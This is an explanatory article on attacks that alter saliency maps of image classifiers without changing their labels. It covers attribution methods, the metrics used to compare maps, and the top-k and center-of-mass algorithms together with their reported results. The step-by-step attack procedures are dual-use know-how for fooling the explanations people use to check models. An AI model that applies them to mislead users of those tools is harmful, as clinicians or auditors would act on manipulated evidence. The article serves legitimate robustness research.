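# Untargeted attacks that scramble feature rankings in saliency maps

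## Saliency maps, attribution methods and how two maps are compared

A saliency map is a heatmap of an image in which each pixel's brightness shows how much that pixel mattered to a classifier's decision. The classifier is usually a deep neural network, which takes in a picture and returns a label such as "trailer truck" without an explanation. An attribution method computes an importance score for each pixel. People use the maps to check whether a network relied on the object or on something incidental in the background, and they tend to assume that two nearly identical pictures with the same label will have nearly identical maps.

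That assumption can fail badly. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered photographs by at most 8 steps per pixel on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Each altered photograph looked the same as its original, and the network gave both the same label. But in the paper's three opening examples, each using a different popular attribution method, the bright region of the map moved to parts of the picture that a person would not consider important. The researchers found these alterations with an optimization procedure that searched for a large change in the map in no particular direction, which makes this an untargeted attack on the attribution.

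An attack that changes the map but not the label harms only people who use the map, but for a doctor the harm may be serious. Suppose a network correctly labels a tissue image malignant and the map highlights one section. The clinician examines that section, may take a biopsy there, and may look for similar features in other patients. If an indistinguishable image, also correctly labeled malignant, has a map that highlights a different section, the clinician may biopsy that section instead. Ghorbani and colleagues offer this as a hypothetical case; their experiments used everyday photographs, not medical scans. Clinical use of maps is realistic, though. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, computed maps for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, and suggested that specialists could consult them when deciding borderline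 grades. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, add that such users often lack the technical background to notice a manipulated map.

A gradient map measures how sensitive the network is at one exact input, so the maps of the original and altered images can differ and both be correct. Because the network's sensitivities differ sharply between neighboring inputs, Ghorbani and colleagues locate the fragility in the network rather than in the attribution method, though the practical problem for the clinician is the same either way.

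### The score that the map explains

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the class score S. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σⱼ exp(S(j))

Attribution methods can explain either a class's score before softmax or its probability after softmax, and the work on attacks mostly explains the predicted class's score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred the score when they generated images to represent a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. A class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, so it mixes evidence for that class with evidence against the rest.

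Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, gave a second reason to attribute the score before the sigmoid rather than the sigmoid's output. A sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and gives 0.5 at zero. Suppose it is applied to the sum of two inputs. If the inputs are 50 and 0, the output is almost exactly 1, and the first input receives credit for the whole rise of 0.5. If both inputs are 100, the output can rise no further, so each receives only 0.25, even though the first input is now twice as strong. The score before the sigmoid avoids this problem because it has no upper limit.

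### Three attribution methods

The simple gradient is the oldest and cheapest of the three methods. Simonyan and colleagues motivated it with a linear model, S(x) = w·x + b, where the size of each weight wⱼ plainly measures the importance of pixel j. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the score. The simple gradient map is therefore

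Gⱼ(x) = |∂S(x)/∂xⱼ|

A large value means that the score is sensitive to small changes in pixel j. For color images, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three values for red, green and blue. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation that computes gradients during training. In a linear model the map would be the same for every image, so an attacker could not change it by altering the image, but in a deep network it varies from image to image.

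The simple gradient can assign zero importance to an input that changed the output. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the method gives the input no importance, even though the input alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

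Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the image with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of a signal, often a black image. The method follows the straight line from the baseline to the image, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance that each pixel has traveled:

IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

The attributions then add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. Software replaces the integral with a sum over M evenly spaced points:

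IGⱼ(x) ≈ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × (1/M) × Σₖ ∂S(x′ + (k/M)(x − x′))/∂xⱼ, for k = 1, …, M

On the one-input network, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The exact attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the output. The sum is 0.8 with M = 5 and 0.98 with M = 100 (counting the slope at the kink as zero). Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the exact value, and they advise checking it against completeness. Ghorbani and colleagues used M = 100.

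Integrated gradients can give different attributions for the same input when the baseline changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each input receives ½. With the baseline (1, 0), the first input receives 0 and the second receives 1. Both results are correct for their baselines. Anyone measuring an attack must therefore hold the baseline fixed, or part of the measured change will come from the baseline.

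DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also uses a baseline, which they call a reference, but it does not walk along a path. It runs the network once on the reference and once on the image, and records how far each unit's activation differs between the two runs. It then distributes the difference in the output backward, layer by layer, so that the contributions of the inputs add up to the whole difference. The working quantity is the multiplier, a unit's contribution divided by its own difference from the reference. Multipliers combine across layers as derivatives do in the chain rule:

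m(xᵢ → z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ → yⱼ) × m(yⱼ → z)

For a connection in a linear layer the multiplier is simply the weight. For a nonlinearity such as ReLU, the version of DeepLIFT used in the attack experiments applies the Rescale rule, which divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input:

m = (f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′)

Here z is the unit's input for the image and z′ its input for the reference. When the two nearly coincide, the ordinary derivative takes the place of the ratio. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the whole procedure amounts to ordinary backpropagation with this ratio in place of each nonlinearity's derivative, followed by multiplication with xⱼ − x′ⱼ:

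DeepLIFTⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∂*S(x)/∂xⱼ

The star marks the modified derivative. On the one-input network, the ReLU receives 1 at the reference and −1 at the input, so its output falls from 1 to 0 and its multiplier is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = ½. The linear steps before and after it each have a multiplier of −1, so the product of the three multipliers is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 between the reference and the input gives 1, which matches integrated gradients.

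DeepLIFT and integrated gradients are not guaranteed to agree. DeepLIFT averages the slope at each nonlinearity separately, whereas integrated gradients average the slope of the whole network, and averages do not obey the chain rule in general. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT approximated integrated gradients well in most of their tests, especially on simple models, but not on recurrent networks whose units multiply one another. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function. DeepLIFT does need less computation, since it takes one backward pass and integrated gradients take one per step.

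The methods also differ in how abruptly their scores can jump. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a single ReLU that subtracts 10 from its input. Its gradient is 0 just below 10 and 1 just above it, while the DeepLIFT contribution, measured from a reference of zero, grows continuously from 0 as the input passes 10. Sarpong and Commey list continuity among the properties that raw gradient maps lack in practice. The other two methods are also vulnerable, since Ghorbani and colleagues open with three examples of large shifts, only one of which uses the simple gradient.

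### Normalization

Before comparing maps, Ghorbani and colleagues take the absolute value of every score and divide by the sum over all features:

Iⱼ(x) = |aⱼ(x)| / Σᵢ |aᵢ(x)|

where a is the output of any of the three methods. The normalized scores add up to 1. Taking absolute values discards the difference between a pixel that raises the class score and one that lowers it, so the map records only how strongly each pixel matters.

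Without the division, a perturbation could look successful just by doubling every score, even though the pixels would keep their order and a person looking at the heatmap would probably see no difference. The division cancels such uniform changes. It also fixes the total, so an attack on the normalized map has to move importance from some pixels to others.

### The attack as a constrained problem

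Let x be the image and δ the perturbation that the attacker adds to it. The attacker wants to

maximize D(I(x), I(x + δ)) over δ,

subject to |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j, and label(x + δ) = label(x).

D measures how different two maps are. Ghorbani and colleagues left the choice of D open and tried several. Maximizing the first reduces the importance of the pixels that ranked highest in the original map. The perturbation budget ε caps the change in each pixel value, so ε = 8 allows every pixel to change by about 3 percent of the full brightness range at once. Wang and Kong (2024) instead cap the overall Euclidean length of δ, which would allow a large change concentrated in a few pixels, so their ε values are not directly comparable with those of Ghorbani and colleagues. The second condition keeps the label fixed but does not restrict the network's confidence, though confidence did not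 change significantly in the experiments of Ghorbani and colleagues.

The better-known adversarial attacks on classifiers do the opposite and try to make the network output a wrong label. A targeted attribution attack keeps the label but steers the map toward a pattern chosen in advance. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (Wang and Kong, 2022) contrasts one such attack, by Dombrowski and colleagues, with the untargeted kind.

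### Four ways to compare two maps

In an invented example, six pixels form a grid of two rows and three columns, with A, B and C on top and D, E and F below. Their raw scores add up to 50 before the perturbation and 100 after it.

| Pixel | Column, row | Raw score before | Raw score after | Normalized before | Normalized after | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 18 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1 | 4 |
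| B | 2, 1 | 13 | 24 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3, 1 | 4 | 30 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1, 2 | 8 | 6 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 3 | 6 |
| E | 2, 2 | 5 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 4 | 5 |
| F | 3, 2 | 2 | 18 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 6 | 3 |

Pixel B shows the effect of normalization. Its raw score nearly doubles, yet its share of the total slips from 0.26 to 0.24.

Top-k intersection is the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that are still in the top k after the perturbation. With k = 3, the top set changes from A, B and D to C, B and F. Only B stays in the top set, so the intersection is 1/3. Two unrelated maps of n pixels would share k/n of their top pixels on average, which is ½ here, so this perturbation changed the top set slightly more than a random map would on average. Ghorbani and colleagues used k = 1,000 for photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, and k = 100 for the much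 smaller CIFAR-10 images.

Spearman's ρ takes all the pixels into account. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks, and when no two scores tie it reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dⱼ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dⱼ is the difference between pixel j's two ranks. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly reversed ones. The squared differences for A to F are 9, 0, 16, 9, 1 and 9, which sum to 44, and so ρ = 1 − 264/210 ≈ −0.26. Squaring gives the pixels that travel farthest the most weight: C alone supplies 16 of the 44.

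The center of mass is the average position in the map, with each position weighted by its normalized importance:

C(x) = Σ I(x)ᵢⱼ × (i, j)

The map's center of mass moves from column 1.60, row 1.30 before the perturbation to column 2.28, row 1.32 afterward. The displacement is the straight-line distance, √(0.68² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.68 pixels, almost all of it to the right. Of the four measures, only this one uses pixel locations. Shuffling both maps in the same way would not change the other three, a weakness that matters later for comparisons with random noise.

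Kendall's τ works with pairs of pixels. A pair counts +1 if its two pixels stand in the same order in both maps and −1 if the order flips, and τ is the average over all pairs:

τ = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ sign(Iᵢ − Iⱼ) × sign(I′ᵢ − I′ⱼ), over all pairs i < j

where I is the map before and I′ the map after. Six pixels make 15 pairs. Six of these keep their order and nine flip, so τ = (6 − 9)/15 = −0.20. Like ρ it runs from −1 to 1, but the two numbers usually differ for the same pair of maps, and readers have to check which one a paper reports. Wang and Kong wrote in 2022 that all earlier studies of attribution robustness used Kendall's measure and included Ghorbani and colleagues in that list, although the latter defined their rank correlation as Spearman's.

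Some papers define Kendall's measure as the share of pairs in the same order, which runs from 0 to 1. In the example, that share is 6/15 = 0.40. Without ties, τ = 2 × share − 1, so a value of 0.4 means clear agreement if it is τ but mild disagreement if it is the share.

The 2024 paper by Wang and Kong defines the Kendall value as the share of pixel pairs that keep their order, but its numbers fit τ better. For simple gradient maps of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network under attack, it reports a Kendall value of 0.15 and a top-k intersection of 0.34. If 0.15 were a share, the attack would have flipped 85 percent of all pairs. That is close to a full reversal, which should leave far fewer than a third of the top pixels in the top k. Wang and Kong most likely computed τ and described it loosely.

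## The top-k attack: pushing importance off the highest-ranked pixels

The top-k attack tries to reduce the importance of the pixels that ranked highest in the original map. Ghorbani and colleagues posted it in October 2017 and published the final version at the AAAI conference in July 2019. It is still in use, and *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) lists it among the common attacks on attributions. The attacker needs full access to the network because every step requires derivatives of its output.

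### The algorithm

The attack starts from an image x, a perturbation budget ε, a number of pixels k, a number of steps P and a step size α. It computes the normalized map I(x) and records which k pixels have the highest scores. This set, B, stays the same for the rest of the attack, even if other pixels overtake its members. The attack then looks for an altered image x̃ that maximizes

D(x, x̃) = −Σ I(x̃)ⱼ, summed over the pixels j in B

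The sum is the share of all importance that the original top pixels still hold in the new map, and because of the minus sign, D increases as this share falls. If the raw scores inside B add up to A and those outside add up to R, the share is A/(A + R). The attack can lower it by shrinking A or raising R, and is untargeted in the sense that it doesn't matter which outside pixels gain.

Starting from x⁰ = x, each step computes

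xᵖ = xᵖ⁻¹ + α × sign(∇D)

The gradient ∇D measures how D responds to a small change in each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each response, so every pixel value with a nonzero derivative moves up or down by exactly α. This step raises D more than any other step that changes no pixel value by more than α, as long as D is roughly linear over that distance. The algorithm then clips the perturbation by moving any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit.

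After P steps, the algorithm discards any of the P altered images that the network labels differently from the original. It returns the remaining image with the largest D.

The attack uses the label only in this last selection, so the search can pass through images with a wrong label on the way to a good one. In an invented example, a network has two inputs and two classes. The first class scores S = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), and the rival class always scores 0.2. At x = (0.6, −0.6) the first class wins, and all the importance lies on the first input. With k = 1, α = 0.25 and ε = 1, the attack lowers x₁ and raises x₂ at every step.

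| Step | x₁, x₂ | Score of first class | Label | Map of first class's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, −0.60 | 0.60 | first class | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0.35, −0.35 | 0.35 | first class | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0.10, −0.10 | 0.10 | rival | 1, 0 |
| 3 | −0.15, 0.15 | 0.15 | rival | 0, 1 |
| 4 | −0.40, 0.40 | 0.40 | first class | 0, 1 |

The top-k attack continues even when the label changes, and it returns the input from step 4, which has the original label and a completely reversed map. An attack that didn't allow the label to change would get stuck at step 1 with the map unchanged.

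The late check also has a drawback. If the search crosses into another class and stays there, the algorithm must return an early, weaker image, and if none of the P images keeps the label, it has nothing to return. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) instead takes some account of the prediction at each step. Its attack maximizes the change in the map minus a small penalty for any change in the network's log-probabilities.

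Ghorbani and colleagues' analysis of a two-layer network gives a reason to expect the label to survive without such a penalty. If the hidden units have perpendicular weight vectors, the map changes fastest along one of those vectors, while the class score changes fastest along a weighted sum of all of them. If 100 units contribute equally to that sum, the angle between the two directions is arccos(1/√100), or about 84 degrees, so a move that disturbs the map strongly has little effect on the score. They also measured the angle for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a real network and concluded that the fragility of the map can be orthogonal to the fragility of the prediction.

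In their experiments, Ghorbani and colleagues ran the attack for P = 300 steps of size α = 0.5. With a budget of ε = 8, a pixel value can reach its limit in 16 steps and cross from one limit to the other in 32. The 284 steps left after the first 16 are enough for almost nine full crossings, so the attack can reverse early changes that turn out badly once the other pixels have moved. The search is much coarser at ε = 1, where each pixel value can reach its limit in two steps and take only five positions (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from the original), compared with 33 at ε = 8.

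### ReLU networks and the softplus substitute

Each step uses the gradient of D. For the simple gradient method, D is computed from a map of first derivatives of the class score, so the attack needs the second derivatives, which are the entries of the input Hessian. A ReLU has a slope of either 0 or 1, so a ReLU network divides the space of images into regions where the score is a linear function of the pixels. Within each region the gradient map is constant and its derivative is zero. Since sign(0) is 0, the attack never leaves the starting image.

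The map jumps at the borders between regions, but a derivative taken inside a region contains no information about the jump. In the two-input example, the map is (1, 0) at steps 0, 1 and 2 and (0, 1) from step 3 on, yet the ReLU network's derivatives at the starting point don't indicate that lowering x₁ and raising x₂ will eventually reverse the map.

Ghorbani and colleagues get around this by replacing each ReLU with a smooth approximation while they compute the steps:

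softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ)

The slope of softplus rises gradually from 0 to 1. It is 0.12 at z = −2, 0.50 at z = 0 and 0.88 at z = 2. The slope's own derivative is 0.10, 0.25 and 0.10 at the same points and is never exactly zero, so the attack has a direction to push each unit, even where the ReLU map is flat. In the example, the first input's share under softplus starts at 0.65 and falls to 0.59, 0.52, 0.46 and 0.40 over the four steps.

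The attack works on the substitute, but the network people use still has ReLUs. The two networks share weights but compute different functions, so success on one does not guarantee success on the other. Ghorbani and colleagues report that their perturbed images are also effective against the original ReLU network.

A test by Mehrpanah and colleagues shows how far a substitute can drift from the original. As a possible defense, they permanently replaced the ReLUs in a trained ResNet-50, a common image network, with a smoother function. Accuracy on a ten-class subset of ImageNet fell from 77 to 10 percent, the level of guessing, and the measured sensitivity of the maps fell to 0.00. Anyone who had evaluated an attack on that substitute would have concluded that the maps were perfectly stable. The damage depends on how closely the smooth function follows the ReLU, and retraining can avoid it.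 When Ghorbani and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 network with softplus to measure angles, its accuracy stayed at 73 percent.

Mehrpanah and colleagues avoid the substitution in their own evaluation by explaining a different quantity. They attribute the logarithm of the class probability, where the work described so far attributes the score before softmax:

log P(c) = S(c) − log Σₖ exp(S(k))

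Inside one region of a ReLU network, each class score S(k) has a constant gradient wₖ. The gradient of the log-probability is then

∇ log P(c) = Σₖ P(k) × (w_c − wₖ)

The probabilities P(k) vary with the image even where the wₖ do not, so this gradient varies too. Its derivative is therefore generally not zero, and the attack can run on the real network. Their version takes ten steps and maximizes the distance between the two maps after scaling each to unit length. On an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, the distance averaged 0.61 out of a maximum of 2, which corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees between the maps. The results varied widely from image to image.

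Changing the quantity brings back the mixed evidence that led Simonyan and colleagues to prefer the score, and the attack no longer tests the maps that Ghorbani and colleagues studied. The formula also implies that all the variation inside a region comes from softmax, so the gradient still gives no information about where the ReLU borders lie, even though the wₖ change abruptly there.

The method fails on normalized maps when the network has only two classes. The sum then has a single nonzero term, P(2) × (w₁ − w₂). Moving the image within the region changes only the length of this vector, so the normalized map is constant there and the attack again has no gradient to follow. For a network that only separates malignant from benign images, an attack on normalized maps would still need softplus or some other smooth substitute.

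### Why the attack optimizes a surrogate

Top-k intersection changes only in jumps, when a pixel enters or leaves the top k. Like the saliency map of a ReLU network, it therefore has no useful gradient. The attack instead minimizes a smooth surrogate, the share of importance held by the original top pixels. That share can fall a great deal without changing the intersection.

The following invented maps have six pixels each, and k = 3.

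| Map | Original top three | Other three | Share of original top three | Top-3 intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image, before | .30, .25, .20 | .10, .08, .07 | .75 | |
| First image, after | .20, .19, .18 | .15, .14, .14 | .57 | 3/3 |
| Second image, before | .18, .17, .17 | .16, .16, .16 | .52 | |
| Second image, after | .16, .16, .16 | .18, .17, .17 | .48 | 0/3 |

On the first image, the attack removes .18 of the total importance from the top three pixels, but all three stay in the top three. On the second, it removes only .04 and replaces all three. The result depends on the gap between the top pixels and those just below them, which the surrogate ignores. In a map of a photograph, with tens of thousands of pixels, scores near the threshold are probably close together, so a moderate loss of importance should usually push many pixels out of the top k. That makes the surrogate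 a reasonable choice for k = 1,000, but it doesn't guarantee that the top-k set will change on any single image.

The mismatch also affects which image the attack returns. By default the algorithm returns the image with the largest D, but another image along the path may share fewer top-k pixels with the original. In *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping*, Gu, Weng and colleagues (2023) still follow the gradient of the surrogate but return the image that shares the fewest. They also set the step size to ε/10, so that a pixel value needs ten steps to reach its limit at any budget.

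Gu and colleagues applied the attack to class activation maps, which locate the evidence for a class by weighting the outputs of the last convolutional layer. They used a small network trained on German traffic signs and tracked the 15 highest-scoring positions in the map. On one "no entry" sign, a budget of 0.002 displaced one of these positions and a budget of 0.07 displaced twelve. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the paper's search range suggests, 0.07 is about 18 steps on the 0–255 scale, more than twice the largest budget Ghorbani and colleagues used.

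Their main result is a method that proves a safe budget for each image, below which no perturbation can change the set of top positions. For the "no entry" sign, the safe budget was 0.0009. On average, the smallest budget at which the attack changed the set was four to five times the proven one, so in this setting an attacker using the surrogate needs at most about five times the budget of a perfect attack. The proof might also be overcautious, in which case the attack is closer to optimal than this. The comparison covers one small network and counts the displacement of a single position as success, so it does not show how close the attack comes to the lowest possible intersection at a given ε.

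*Manifold Integrated Gradients* defines the top-k attack as minimizing the original scores of the pixels that rank highest in the altered map, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues minimize the new scores of the pixels that ranked highest in the original. For the first image in the table, the reversed formula gives .75 both before and after, since the same three pixels are on top. Its value changes only when different pixels enter the top set, so it follows the intersection more closely but, like the intersection, has no useful gradient. The reversal is probably a notation error, because the sentence introducing the formula describes lowering the scores of the original top features.

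### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

For the main experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues drew 512 images at random from the ImageNet test set, all of which SqueezeNet, a compact pretrained network, classified correctly. They attacked each image with budgets from 1 to 8, using k = 1,000, and repeated the procedure for simple gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT maps. As a control, they used random sign noise of the same size.

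The attack lowered both top-1000 intersection and Spearman's rank correlation far more than the noise did, for all three attribution methods. The maps changed significantly even at ε = 2, which is less than 1 percent of the brightness range. An attack aimed at the map's center of mass did about as well on both measures.

The paper shows most of its averages only as curves, so any figure for the attack is approximate. At ε = 8, random noise left an average overlap of less than 30 percent in the top 1,000 pixels for every attribution method. The attack reduced the overlap much further, so it must have pushed more than 700 of the original 1,000 pixels out of the top 1,000 on average. SqueezeNet's input images have roughly 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated maps would share about 2 percent of their top 1,000.

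The attack was less effective on CIFAR-10 images than on ImageNet photographs, though it again beat random noise on both measures. Ghorbani and colleagues used 750 CIFAR-10 test images, k = 100 and their own network with six convolutional layers. They suggest the maps were more robust because CIFAR-10 images have fewer pixels. The budget limits each pixel value separately, so the attacker can combine more small changes in a larger image. Their analysis of simple models also predicts that fragility grows with input size.

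The comparison is consistent with that prediction but cannot isolate it, because the two experiments used different networks as well as different images. The intersection scores are also not directly comparable. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so its top 100 make up about 10 percent of the map, and chance alone would produce an overlap of about 10 percent. On ImageNet, the top-k share and the chance overlap are both about 2 percent. This difference may account for some of the apparent resistance of CIFAR-10 maps in top-k intersection, though the rank correlation does not depend on k.

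Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) later ran the same iterative algorithm against integrated gradients on four datasets to test a defense. Their paper, *Robust Attribution Regularization*, gives exact numbers for ordinarily trained networks, which show how well the attack works without a defense.

| Dataset | k | Top-k intersection | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 47% | 0.18 |
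| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100 | 39% | 0.46 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 100 | 54% | 0.68 |
| Flower (photographs) | 1,000 | 8% | 0.50 |

The flower photographs had the largest loss in top-k intersection, with about 920 of the 1,000 top pixels dropping out. Yet a τ of 0.50 means that, ties aside, about three quarters of all pixel pairs kept their order. An attack aimed only at the top of the ranking could easily produce this combination, because the surrogate does not reward reordering the pixels below. The handwritten digits show the opposite pattern, with a moderate loss at the top and a very low τ. Most of a digit image is blank background, and many of those pixels probably have scores so close to zero that a slight disturbance reorders them.

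Chen and colleagues chose Kendall's measure because, on the traffic signs and flowers, Spearman's correlation was often too high given how different the maps looked. The Spearman values of Ghorbani and colleagues may therefore understate the visible change on some photographs. Top-k intersection can overstate the change, since it counts a pixel as lost even if the importance has moved only to its neighbor. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the displacement of the center of mass matched their visual impression of the maps better than Spearman's correlation or top-k intersection did.

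They do not suggest that the attack makes saliency maps meaningless, and they note that attacks on labels did not make neural networks useless either. They advise using and evaluating attribution methods with caution, and are most concerned about uses that depend on the scores of individual pixels or small groups of pixels, because those scores proved sensitive even to random noise.

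## The center-of-mass attack: moving the map across the image

The top-k attack takes importance away from certain pixels, but its objective has no term for where that importance goes. Ghorbani and colleagues designed a second attack to move the map as far across the image as possible, reasoning that the center of mass of a saliency map often captures the user's attention. It maximizes

D(x, x̃) = ‖C(x̃) − C(x)‖

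where C(x) is the center of mass of the map for image x, so D is the displacement in pixels.

The rest of the algorithm is the same as in the top-k attack, including the signed steps, the clipping and the late check of the label. The paper's three opening examples all use the center-of-mass attack at ε = 8. In each, the attack badly disrupted the saliency map while making the network more confident in its label. For a picture labeled "hay", confidence rose from 66.2 to 99.6 percent.

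An invented map of three columns and three rows shows the calculation. The last two columns of the table are explained below.

| Column, row | Importance before | Importance after | Weight, center attack | Weight, top-k attack (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.35 | 0.05 | −1.78 | −0.85 |
| 2, 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.98 | −0.85 |
| 3, 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.18 | +0.15 |
| 1, 2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −1.18 | −0.85 |
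| 2, 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.38 | +0.15 |
| 3, 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | +0.42 | +0.15 |
| 1, 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.58 | +0.15 |
| 2, 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | +0.22 | +0.15 |
| 3, 3 | 0.00 | 0.20 | +1.02 | +0.15 |

Before the perturbation, the three columns hold 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 of the importance, so the center's column coordinate is 1 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.30 + 3 × 0.15 = 1.60. The same calculation for the rows gives 1.50. After the perturbation, the center is at column 2.40, row 2.10, which is 0.80 to the right and 0.60 down, so D = √(0.80² + 0.60²) = 1.00.

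### How the gradient weighs pixels

Suppose the attack has reached the "after" map and is about to take another step. It needs to know whether a higher raw score at a given pixel would increase D. Let aₚ be the raw score of the pixel at position p, A the sum of all raw scores, and u an arrow of length 1 that points from the original center to the current one. Then

∂D/∂aₚ = u · (p − C(x̃)) / A

The dot product measures how far the pixel lies ahead of the current center in the direction of travel. Pixels ahead of the center have positive weights and pixels behind it have negative ones. In the example, u = (0.8, 0.6). The table omits the common factor 1/A from the weights. The bottom right pixel has the largest weight because it lies farthest ahead.

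The top-k attack uses only two weights. If s is the share of importance that the original top pixels still hold (here 0.15), each of those pixels has weight −(1 − s)/A and every other pixel has weight s/A. Extra importance in the middle of the grid therefore helps the top-k attack exactly as much as extra importance in the bottom right corner. For the center attack, the middle pixel is slightly behind the current center, so raising its importance would move the center back.

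Neither attack can set the raw scores directly, so each uses the map's derivatives to convert its weights into changes to the pixel values.

The weights grow in proportion to distance, so moving 2 percent of the total importance by 100 pixels shifts the center by 2 pixels, as much as moving 20 percent by 10 pixels. The attack can therefore succeed by spreading faint importance over a distant part of the photograph while much of the bright region stays in place. Importance that moves at right angles to the direction in which the center is moving has no effect on D to first order.

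### The undefined first step

The arrow u is the displacement divided by its own length. At the unaltered image the displacement is zero, so u is 0/0 and the gradient is undefined. The published algorithm starts from that image, but Ghorbani and colleagues do not explain how it takes the first step, either in the paper or in the overview of their released code (*InterpretationFragility*, under the user name amiratag).

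The code evidently gets past this point, though. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) adapted the code in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* and used the center attack to move maps a considerable distance. None of the three changes they list concerns the starting point.

An implementer could solve the problem by adding a tiny random perturbation before the first step or by choosing the initial direction by hand. Squaring the distance would not work, because the gradient at the start would be defined but zero, so the sign function would return 0 and the attack would never move. The softplus substitution might solve the problem by accident. If the original center comes from the ReLU network and the current center from its softplus copy, the two differ slightly before the first step, and the attack would then push the current center further in the direction of that difference.

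The starting direction can affect the result. Near the original image, if a small perturbation moves the center to the left, reversing all its signs moves the center about equally far to the right, and both increase D at the same rate. Once the center has moved, however, following the gradient moves it farther in the same direction. If the bright region is near the left edge and the attack starts by moving the center left, the center can't move far. Running the attack from several starting directions and keeping the result with the largest displacement would reduce this risk.

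### Displacement results

In experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the center attack moved the center of mass farther than the top-k attack did. The two attacks had similar effects on top-k intersection and Spearman's correlation, even though the center attack doesn't directly target the top pixels. A map's center can move far only if importance leaves the areas where it was concentrated, and these usually contain the top pixels. In the grid above, the original top three pixels fall from 65 to 15 percent of the importance, although the example was built only to move the center.

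Ghorbani and colleagues plot the displacements on an axis that ends at 80 pixels for ImageNet and 6 pixels for CIFAR-10. The average displacement therefore stayed below about 35 percent of the image's width on ImageNet and 19 percent on CIFAR-10.

Wang and colleagues tested both attacks on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs. They multiplied the simple gradient by the pixel values and ran each attack for 50 steps at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16. For every measure, they plotted the average against the logarithm of the budget and reported the area under the curve.

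| Measure (area under the curve) | Center attack, 200 images | Top-k attack, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement of the center | 24.41 | 22.45 |
| Top-1000 intersection | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Spearman's ρ | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Cosine distance | 1.01 | 0.93 |

Each doubling of the budget adds 1 to the curve's width, so the curve is 3 wide and an unchanged map would have an intersection of 3. Dividing by 3 gives an average intersection of about 24 percent for either attack. The center attack displaced the center only 9 percent more than the top-k attack did, and part of that gap could be chance because the two attacks ran on different numbers of images. This fits the pattern Ghorbani and colleagues found, but suggests the center attack's advantage in displacement can be small.

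Wang and colleagues computed their center attack on the gradient map alone, then measured how the same altered images affected other maps. The center of the integrated gradients map moved by 17.34, compared with only 14.17 under a top-k attack computed directly on integrated gradients. For moving the center, the choice of objective apparently mattered more than attacking the map being measured, though the same caution about different sets of images applies.

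Displacements in pixels are hard to compare between datasets because they can make saliency maps look much more fragile on larger images. Under the top-k attack, Wang and colleagues measured a displacement of 2.93 pixels for gradient maps on CIFAR-10 and 22.45 on ImageNet, a ratio of nearly 8. But their ImageNet images are 7 times as wide, so the maps moved about equally far relative to image width.

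Some later work uses the attack but not the displacement measure. *DANCE* (2020) introduces a way to improve saliency maps using decoys, which are altered copies of the image. It tests its maps against the center attack, the top-k attack and a targeted attack, and scores all three by a general measure of how sensitive the map is to small changes in the input.

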